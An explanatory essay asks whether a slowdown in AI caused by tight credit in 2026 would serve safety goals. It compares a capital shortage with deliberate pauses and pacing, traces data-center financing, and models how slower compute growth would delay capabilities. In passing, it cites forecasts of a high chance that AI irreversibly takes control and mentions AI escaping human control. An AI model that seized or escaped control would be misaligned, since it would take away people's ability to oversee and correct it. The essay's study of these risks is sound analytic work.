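# Would a slowdown in AI caused by a shortage of capital serve safety goals?

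## Two ways AI development could slow down, and what would count as serving safety

Building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now takes more money than the companies building them earn, so they rely increasingly on lenders and investors. Development could slow down because lenders and investors stop providing money, or because developers or governments decide that AI is becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make it safe. By the end of 2026 both had become practical possibilities. Investors had been selling off AI companies' bonds since October, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). A month before the selloff began, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had backed a call from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to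 slow their own work. Anyone who wants AI to slow down for safety's sake has reason to ask whether a shortage of money would serve the same purpose.

### What the money buys and where it comes from

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest existing level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its greatest need is compute, the computing capacity, measured in chips or operations, used to train models, study them and run them for customers. The chips sit in data centers, which need cooling, network links and a great deal of electricity. Developers also spend heavily on researchers and engineers, but equipment is the reason they need outside capital on a large scale. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, uses the rule of thumb that a quarter of the money for a new data center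 goes to the building and three quarters to the computing equipment inside it. The credit-rating agency S&P estimates six companies' spending on data centers and AI at more than $7 trillion for 2025 to 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

Most of the builders are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A developer without enough data centers of its own rents capacity from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Neoclouds are companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow money to buy AI chips and rent them out.

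The hyperscalers at first paid for AI out of earnings, but for some of them earnings are no longer enough. Moltzen (2026) points out in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* that Amazon took in $42.4 billion of cash from its operations in the quarter that ended in September 2026 and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Selling new shares could fill such a gap, and young AI developers have raised much of their money that way. But Aldasoro and colleagues think share sales are a poor fit for data centers, because AI share prices swing widely, companies can sell new shares only during short periods, and each sale dilutes the existing owners.

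The remaining option is borrowing, which hyperscalers do by selling bonds. By late November 2026, Amazon had issued $63 billion of them in dollars and the equivalent of about $36 billion in other currencies, according to Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). Builders also use private credit, which means loans that specialized funds negotiate directly with a borrower and usually hold until repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues report that private-credit loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by the start of 2026. A neocloud can also pledge its chips as security. CoreWeave has said it will avoid expensive unsecured debt in favor of cheaper loans backed by Nvidia chips, according to CFi.CN's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026).

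Some of the borrowing is indirect. A hyperscaler may sign a long lease on a data center owned by a separate company, which was set up for that one project and takes out the loan. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, also from the Bank for International Settlements, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, describes a Federal Reserve report on seven companies with $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt.

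Brill concludes that the pace of AI building depends in part on whether bond investors keep buying. Brill is an interested party, managing bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may hold the debt in question. But Amazon's quarterly results support the same conclusion. Brill also expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029. If that is right, they will need outside funding for a couple more years.

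AI capability depends less on new construction than construction depends on borrowing. More compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, but better methods also raise capability, and researchers can find some of them using the chips they already have.

### A shortage of capital, a pause, and two things easily taken for them

In a finance-driven slowdown, AI development slows because capital becomes scarce or expensive, without anyone having chosen this for safety reasons. The slowdown can be mild, or it can be a bust, in which investment collapses and many lenders lose money. A deliberate pause is a halt, agreed or imposed for safety reasons, to work that makes frontier models more capable.

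The two kinds of slowdown differ in what they restrict, not only in motive. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes several possible pauses. In the simplest, the government would require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which means running finished models and not training new ones. Companies could keep using every chip and earning money from it. A shortage of capital, by contrast, delays new data centers but leaves companies free to use the chips they already own as they like, including to train the most dangerous model they can.

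Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says explicitly that this does not mean an end to training. One of AI Futures' versions would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish, leaving about 5% for improving capabilities. Another would let companies use a model in their research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. AI Futures treats a temporary pause as a stopgap until rules like these are ready and training can resume.

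A fall in share prices doesn't by itself cancel a data center that a company has the cash to build or has already borrowed for. In October 2026 the technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell back to its mid-May level, according to The Economist, as cited in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Yet in the week from October 29, by Moltzen's count, four companies raised $50 billion and another 15 billion euros to keep building. A fall in share prices can slow AI development when a company was counting on selling new shares, or when the same news makes lenders less willing to lend.

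### When delay helps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sums up the basic case for restraint as "Safety progress takes time." If developers reach a new level of capability before anyone knows how to control models at that level, the result could be catastrophic. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that safety progress would still take time even if AI systems did most of the research.

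Delay therefore helps only if protections improve faster than the dangers grow while it lasts. These protections include alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend), monitoring, security, outside testing and law.

On a simple model, a slowdown serves safety when it cuts capability growth by a larger fraction than it cuts protective work. Suppose capability grows at a rate *c* each year and has to rise by an amount *D* before models can do catastrophic harm. That leaves *D/c* years. If protective work advances at a rate *s* each year, the protection in place when the dangerous models arrive is *s* × *D/c*. If the threshold is four years off, halving *c* moves it to eight years and doubles the protection, provided *s* stays the same. But if *s* also halves, because safety teams lose their funding along with everyone else, the dangerous models arrive four years later with the same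 protection in place as there would have been without the slowdown.

Real rates are not constant. Capability growth could jump once a slowdown ends, and criminals could find new uses for existing models even while the most advanced models stop improving. A year gained early may also be worth less than a year gained late. AI Futures want most of the delay to come when AI is already speeding up its own development, because going too fast is riskiest then and the models available to help with safety work are at their best. For similar reasons, Carlsmith puts particular weight on having the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Lenders have no reason to time a slowdown that way, because they pull back when they doubt they will be repaid.

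AI Futures uses illustrative numbers to show how much a well-timed slowdown could achieve. Suppose that at full speed it takes a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Rules that tie progress to evidence of safety might lower that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. No one has measured these quantities, and a 40% risk would still be appalling. But the example shows why people who accept anything like these numbers care so much about whether a slowdown is the right kind.

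### Five questions and a political one

A comparison between a shortage of capital and a deliberate pause comes down to five questions about what each would do.

1. How much does the growth of capabilities slow? Spending can fall by half without halving progress, since old chips keep running and methods keep improving. A pause can leak as well. AI Futures note that, under their strictest rule, companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers could still make models cheaper to run.

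2. What builds up meanwhile? A hardware overhang is a pile of chips that accumulates while developers hold back frontier training, so that a larger jump is possible on restart. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of improved methods that nobody has yet used in a large training run. Either could turn a slow period into a sudden one.

3. Who slows first? A shortage of capital falls first on companies that have to borrow or sell shares, whether they are careful or reckless. An agreement falls on those who sign it and those whom a regulator can reach.

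4. What do people use the time for? This is *s* in the arithmetic. A pause might come with a requirement to do safety research. A company short of cash has to decide what to cut.

5. What ends the slowdown? Capital can come back as soon as investors expect a profit. A pause can have exit criteria, conditions stated in advance that must be met before it ends, though governments may write them badly or abandon them under pressure.

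The sixth question is how a bust would affect belief in AI risk. People who warn of that risk have said for years that AI will soon be very powerful, and to much of the public a bust would look like proof that it won't. A bust would be weaker evidence of that than it seems. Losing money can slow AI development, but funding is only a rough indicator of what investors expect, and those expectations can change because of interest rates or the failure of one large borrower, even if investors have learned nothing about what the models can do. Brill describes the central credit risk as infrastructure getting ahead of demand, which could happen even if the models are very capable. Politicians, whose support a pause would need, may not distinguish a loss of funding from a lack of capability.

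### Who hopes for what

Campaigners for a pause want governments to halt frontier training. The idea became widely known in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some advocates of restraint go further and want the AI safety community to nearly abandon technical research and work on slowing AI down instead, a view Carlsmith rejects. A bust is attractive to campaigners because it needs no treaty. Some also see it as a political opportunity, because AI companies with less money and a worse reputation would find it harder to fight new laws. The blog Continuations recommends a negotiated pause partly to relieve the financial strain on developers, because revenue would have time to catch up with spending if they all slowed together.

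Many people inside the frontier companies now favor pacing. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. They want a slowdown that also binds their rivals, and Amodei expects that developers would lose no commercial advantage in a coordinated one. A bust offers neither the shared limits nor this protection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

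Some critics think AI is overhyped. They expect a bust because, in their view, the products do not earn enough to justify the construction, language models have basic flaws, and each further tenfold increase in compute improves them less than the last. They would see a bust as a correction, and a pause as a precaution against AI that isn't coming. Their financial argument could be right even if their technical one is wrong. Progress sped up sharply in 2026 as AI took on more of the work of building its successors, which is strong evidence against the claim that the technology has stalled but doesn't show whether a given data center will earn enough to repay its loans.

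Finally, some people think any slowdown would be harmful, because it would delay medical and economic benefits and because authoritarian states might not slow down at all. Many of them also doubt that AI could escape human control. A bust would give them another reason to worry, since Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended. AI Futures responds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits humanity might need to slow AI down to survive, but rules out doing so, is in effect planning to die in that case. Yet Carlsmith accepts many of the dangers that opponents list, and adds that restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or provoke a backlash without improving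 safety.

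## The 2026 credit pullback and how dearer money reaches a data center

A lender's loss of confidence in AI reduces the supply of compute only when companies need new money. It does not shut down existing chips or raise the interest on existing fixed-rate loans. The reduction usually comes a year or two after the loss of confidence, which makes the autumn of 2026 hard to interpret. By early December lenders were clearly charging more for loans, but most of any effect on compute would come in 2027 and 2028.

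### From a lender's doubt to a missing chip

Trouble usually starts in the market for existing debt. When investors doubt a data center, they sell its bonds, which lowers the price and raises the yield, the yearly return to someone who buys at the new price and holds the bond until the company repays it. This widens the credit spread, which is the gap between that yield and the yield on a safe benchmark such as US government bonds. The data center loses no money at this point. By late October, the bond manager Pimco had cut its roughly $18 billion investment in a Meta data center and its $10 billion investment in an Oracle one by about half, according to Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Other investors took Pimco's place.

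When the yield on a company's existing bonds rises, the company pays more to borrow the next time it issues a bond. Nobody will buy the new bond at 8% if the old ones yield 12%, so the company has to offer close to 12%. A rise in government bond yields, the benchmark for corporate debt, has the same effect. In October some US government bond yields reached their highest level since 2002, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. This raised costs for every borrower, whatever lenders thought of AI.

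A company may decide to pay. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds in early autumn with a stated interest rate of 7.875%. Investors paid only 98.5 cents on the dollar, and CleanSpark also promised to repay part of the debt in installments, according to Wallstreetcn's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. A discount is interest under another name, since CleanSpark still owes the full dollar. All four high-yield data-center bonds since July had sold at a discount, against three of the ten before them. (High-yield or "junk" bonds are those of borrowers with low credit ratings.)

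Lenders can also ask for safer contracts, either instead of more interest or in addition to it. Morgan Stanley expects that developers will have to repay more of a loan before refinancing it, or bring in a tenant with better credit, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷，大摩警告新交易门槛抬升，“新云”债券波动或加剧* (2026). A banker expected some banks to want stricter protections after Oracle sent the developer of its New Mexico data center a force majeure notice, which claimed that events outside Oracle's control excused it from its obligations because electricity was arriving late. People who know the $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle would have to pay its rent regardless. A small developer without a strong tenant may be unable to meet stricter terms at any interest rate.

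Developers build a data center only if they expect it to return more than the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand. If a project has to return 12% and borrowing alone costs nearly that much, little or nothing is left for the owners. Wallstreetcn reports that some projects were already close to this point by early autumn. Owners in this position can wait, build in stages, build less or cancel the project.

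The chip shortfall comes later still, because a campus takes years to build. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* notes that most hyperscaler bonds run for more than five years, which secures money for multi-year construction. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nscale, a neocloud with a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, had about 25,000 of nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips online in August. If the money for a new campus fails to arrive in late 2026, the resulting compute shortfall begins in about 2028. If the building is already finished and has power, but the owner can't borrow for chips, the delay is shorter and racks are empty within months.

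### What the extra interest costs

Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays it in five equal yearly payments. Each payment is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), where *P* is the sum borrowed, *r* the yearly interest rate and *n* the number of payments. At 7% the neocloud pays about $244 million a year. At 15% it pays about $298 million, roughly 22% more. Total interest more than doubles, from about $219 million to $492 million, but the yearly bill rises much less because most of the total repaid is principal.

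By the same arithmetic, a neocloud that can spend $244 million a year on debt payments can borrow $1 billion at 7% but only about $818 million at 15%. If it buys its chips entirely with debt, it gets only about 18% fewer at the higher rate, even though the rate has more than doubled.

A rise in rates from 7% to 15% does more damage when the loan is longer or the project has little spare cash. Over 15 years, a term that suits a building better than a chip, the yearly payment on $1 billion rises from about $110 million to $171 million, or 56%. Some projects have little cash to absorb an increase. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, whom Schmedders cites, estimates that Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 it owes in debt payments. A new project with that cushion on the five-year loan at 7% would have none left once the rate reached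 about 11.4%. At 15% it would fall some $25 million short every year, and no sensible lender would make the loan. Higher rates may therefore have little effect on a project until they pass a certain level, and then stop it altogether. Bankers seem to see a similar threshold in practice. Yields on the safest data-center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November, and analysts warn that such bonds get much harder to sell as yields approach 8%, according to Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*.

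Borrowers faced rates across the whole range of the example. Wallstreetcn reported that investment-grade bonds (those with good credit ratings) for US data-center projects yielded as much as 7.2% in late October. Volta Infrastructure Holdings borrowed $5 billion that month at more than 11%. Yields on CoreWeave's debt rose above 15% (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, Axios), and the yield on its 2031 bonds later passed 16% (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). But the 15% was the return that buyers demanded on CoreWeave's existing unsecured bonds, not the rate on a new loan, least of all on the chip-backed loans that CoreWeave prefers.

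### June to December 2026

The most quoted figure for the pullback is a fall in global AI debt issuance from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, about 80%. Mills takes it from the Financial Times. In *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断*, the financial journalist 高 summarizes a Morgan Stanley report that contains the same two numbers, so the bank is probably the original source. Its analysts called the fall a pause and did not think capital was running short. They gave three reasons: companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, permits and local politics were holding up data centers, and a jump in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate.

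The 80% figure also compares the busiest month of the year with the second quietest. Issuance for the first nine months came to $466 billion, or about $52 billion a month, so September was less than half the average, still a steep drop. No AI company sold an investment-grade bond in the US market that month, though Amazon raised £4.25 billion in sterling. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), a Reuters story of September 22, describes investors who bid eagerly for bank and industrial bonds but were cautious about AI borrowers.

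October was worse for risky borrowers. On October 16 Mills reported that banks were pulling back to limit their exposure to one industry, and that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. Around $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data center had fallen to prices that signal stress. These problems reflected doubt about AI providers' income. The research firm Gartner expected the providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

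Insurance against default became much more expensive. By October 24, five years of cover on CoreWeave's debt cost 1,145 basis points (11.45%) a year, or over $1.1 million annually for $10 million of debt, according to Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*. Meta's cover reached a record of about 115 basis points. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. Such estimates tend to overstate the odds that investors expect, because they come from market prices, which include a reward for bearing risk. AI companies with low credit ratings borrowed about $14 billion in September but only $5 billion in October, all of it by Volta.

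On Thursday, November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 share index lost $2.5 trillion in value and entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. KSEV Radio's *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), a Reuters story of November 9, reports that some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier said they would be reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from companies such as Anthropic and Google. The story relies on unnamed sources and does not identify the banks, and reluctant banks may still lend. But if even some lenders felt this way, it matters, because guarantees from large technology companies had been the main reason to lend to small ones.

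Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' books had "become full". The property category that includes data centers had grown from 8% to 12% of JPMorgan's commercial real-estate loans in three years. A bank that has reached its lending limit for one industry has to turn down sound projects as well as weak ones, so some of the pullback would have happened even if every banker believed in the technology.

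Then borrowing recovered. AI companies issued $80 billion of debt in the first 29 days of November, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That brought the year's total to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion for all of 2025. If Morgan Stanley's September total comes from a comparable count, they issued around $50 billion in October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a broader Federal Reserve measure had already passed $680 billion by October. AI shares also rallied at the end of November.

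Investors were lending record sums again, but they were charging many borrowers considerably more. A Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, which The News International relayed on December 2, found that the typical spread on data-center projects had widened by 118 basis points in three months. The increase was 15 basis points for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, and 178 for Oracle, which has a lot of debt relative to the cash it generates.

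The junk-bond market began to reopen a few days later. On December 7 the data-center company TeraWulf offered about $5.25 billion of bonds and its competitor Applied Digital about $1.5 billion, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note that is a weaker source than the news reports. TeraWulf wants the money for a Kentucky campus that it expects to finish by 2028 and lease to Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing the rent. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that lenders were growing wary of such deals. It was not yet clear what price investors would accept for the new bonds.

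### What borrowers cancelled and what only cost more

By early December, the pullback had mostly made borrowing more expensive. In early autumn, according to Wallstreetcn, market participants were still saying that no major deal had been withdrawn and that developers were accepting higher costs to get capacity running quickly. CleanSpark and Volta both got their financing. CoreWeave's existing lenders could not raise their rates just because its bonds had fallen in price, so it faced higher borrowing costs only on new debt.

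Some fundraising did fall through. The neocloud Nebius explored a high-yield bond in September and dropped it in October, according to KSEV Radio's Reuters story. But it also took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup that month, partly to buy AI chips, so dropping the bond did not necessarily mean cancelling a data center. Nebius's chief executive estimated that it had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned capacity, according to Parekh.

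Sales of new shares were harder to replace. Firmus, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, shelved a stock-market listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy, a developer building mainly for OpenAI, put its own listing on hold. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, notes that SB Energy has contracts worth $430 billion in future revenue and needs $174 billion of capital to fulfil them, but has not yet completed a data center. If any AI compute is lost because of this autumn's pullback, it will most likely be from projects at that stage, which have customers and plans but still need most of their money.

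Many of the projects that have stalled did so for reasons other than credit. At least 47 large US data centers had been delayed, withdrawn or officially refused in 2026 by mid-October, according to figures from the data firm RegLayer that Parekh cites. The causes were mainly problems with permits, electricity and local opposition. These problems and tight credit can make each other worse. For example, a late grid connection postpones the rent that was to repay the loan, which gives lenders a reason to charge more.

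Large companies plan to keep building. Hyperscalers were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, and Ma reports that they are expected to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts that they will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from an estimated $250 billion in fiscal 2026, according to KSEV Radio. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* gives a Goldman forecast of $1.2 trillion, which seems to cover borrowing by the whole technology sector. Either forecast is good evidence that companies want to keep building but weaker evidence that they will be able to, because Goldman is projecting how much they will try to borrow, and they still have to find lenders. In late October, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, warned of a growing gap between what technology executives think they can raise and what asset managers are willing to hold,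 though it did not predict a credit crunch, 金融界 reports.

Companies have also promised to pay for capacity that doesn't exist yet. EconoTimes reports that more than $1 trillion of the off-balance-sheet commitments the Federal Reserve counted are leases that have not begun. Higher borrowing costs don't give tenants an easy way out of most such leases, although some contracts have exits. Anthropic, for example, can leave its deal with Nscale if a large West Virginia project runs late.

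The biggest reported cut so far is to a forecast. According to Ad Valorem, Bloomberg Intelligence on December 7 lowered its estimate of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by roughly 40%, from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion. It blamed government bond yields, a weak junk-bond market and the cost of unsecured debt, along with delays in power and permits. Spread evenly over four years, the cut is about $129 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what hyperscalers expect to spend in 2027. Neoclouds borrow heavily, so a forecast for them is a poor guide to the industry as a whole. Lenders could also still restore much of the missing spending if they change their minds soon enough, because most of it falls in years that haven't started.

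## How far a shortage of capital would slow AI capabilities

A frontier developer that loses some of the chips it expected falls behind by weeks or months. Only a shortage that holds down the growth of compute year after year could set it back several years, but better methods might make up much of the lost time. The main dispute is over how much they could make up.

### What money buys besides chips

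Effective compute is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which here cover model design, training methods and the choice of data. A developer that uses four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

Better algorithms seem to account for about half or more of recent AI progress. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's result with a sixth of the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate that training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year. The two gains multiply, so comparing their contributions requires logarithms, which put the algorithms' share of growth in effective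 compute at about 54%. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress.

A shortage of capital would limit how much compute developers can buy. It would also affect algorithms, though less directly, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments take nine tenths of the compute a developer spends on research and development, and training only a tenth.

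Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent if a developer can make a better model without a much larger final training run, but needs many chips for the experiments that show how. A shortage of capital would then slow progress mainly by limiting those experiments.

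### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues calculate how a slowdown in compute would affect a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives AI agents software tasks and compares the results with how long human professionals take to do the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes tasks of that length half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human two hours in minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

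The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how fast algorithms improve, given the compute *E* that researchers spend on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *β* and *λ* are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. More experiments raise this growth rate, but as *A* rises, the same experiments yield a smaller percentage gain because the easy ideas have already been found. This growth rate can hold steady only if *E*^*λ* and *A*^*β* grow at the same rate, which happens when algorithmic efficiency grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of experimental compute. Compute has been growing so quickly that, in the model,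 algorithmic efficiency gets close to this pace within months.

Now assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute. Then both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to it, and

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of R&D compute

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They infer that *γ* is constant because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Everything in front of the growth of compute is therefore a fixed number, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

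To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models. Models within each family were built with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If *γ* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope, and it roughly did. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in 30 data points. The figure rose to 95% after they corrected for the fact that Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text. They do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from two families and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. They also inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

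A larger gap for anyone interested in a bust is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the first equation but does not test the second. About half of the result depends on the untested assumption that algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows.

Whitfill and colleagues also considered the case where progress depends on human researchers as well as compute. Using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This assumes that hiring continues as before. In a bust, investors who stopped paying for chips would probably stop paying for new researchers too, which would bring the reduction back toward 50%.

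### Halving the growth of compute, and the seven-year delay

Time horizons have lately grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's revised estimate is that they doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

If R&D compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and its growth rate halves, compute still grows about 2.1-fold a year (the square root of 4.5, because growth compounds). In the model, the horizon's growth rate also halves, so its doubling time rises from 3.5 months to seven. An agent that can handle eight-hour tasks needs a twentyfold longer horizon to handle a working month of about 160 hours. That is 4.3 doublings, which take about 15 months at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one. The slowdown therefore delays month-long tasks by about 15 months, even though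 compute still more than doubles every year.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast much longer delays. They took OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025, and extended them at the final year's growth rate. In their forecast, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks is delayed by seven years.

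The 80% reliability milestone is delayed more than the 50% one because, at any given time, the tasks an agent completes with 80% reliability are shorter. Task length therefore has to double more times after growth in compute starts to slow, and each doubling takes longer than before. A model with diminishing returns to compute fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and predicts longer delays, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

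No lender pulls out in this scenario. OpenAI expected to keep spending more every year, and its spending growth slowed only because that rate could not continue indefinitely. If the model is right, a bust would delay AI capabilities further.

But the seven years also depend on an outdated starting point. The forecast uses the old seven-month trend, which leaves many doublings still to come in 2028. If agents manage eight-hour tasks at the end of 2026 and the 3.5-month trend holds, they reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in spring 2028. A campus that loses its funding now would mostly have supplied compute from about then on, too late for its loss to delay that milestone. METR's more recent work gives no reason to expect a slower trend, though it makes any exact figure less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities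 are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The faster trend also casts doubt on the model's assumption of constant growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began improving faster on most of its measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to let models compute for longer on each question. Perhaps each unit of extra compute now produces more progress, in which case halving the growth of compute would still halve the growth of the time horizon. Or perhaps some progress now comes from a source that doesn't need growing compute. If that source accounted for half of the current pace, halving compute growth would slow progress by only a quarter,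 and the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.5 months to about 4.7 instead of seven.

### Whether software can speed up without more chips

AI itself may be one such source. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until a software-only singularity begins, in which AI systems find better algorithms, become better researchers as a result, and go on to find more, all on existing chips. Their second equation excludes this scenario because it does not include labor, human or artificial, as a limit on new ideas.

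Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this using *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and in Davidson's chart progress explodes five to eight months after AI takes over software research. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns cause progress to peter out. A shortage of capital could slow AI for years if *r* is below 1, but might hardly matter if it is above 1.

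Estimates of *r* may be too high because they come from years in which compute was growing. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from having more compute. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company's new methods are about three times as efficient as last year's when measured at this year's larger scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. The same effect means that a bust would slow algorithmic progress slightly even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

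In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed AI speeding up AI research as plausible by 2030. By November, METR had found strong signs of this at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

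Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that an index combining Anthropic models' scores on many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

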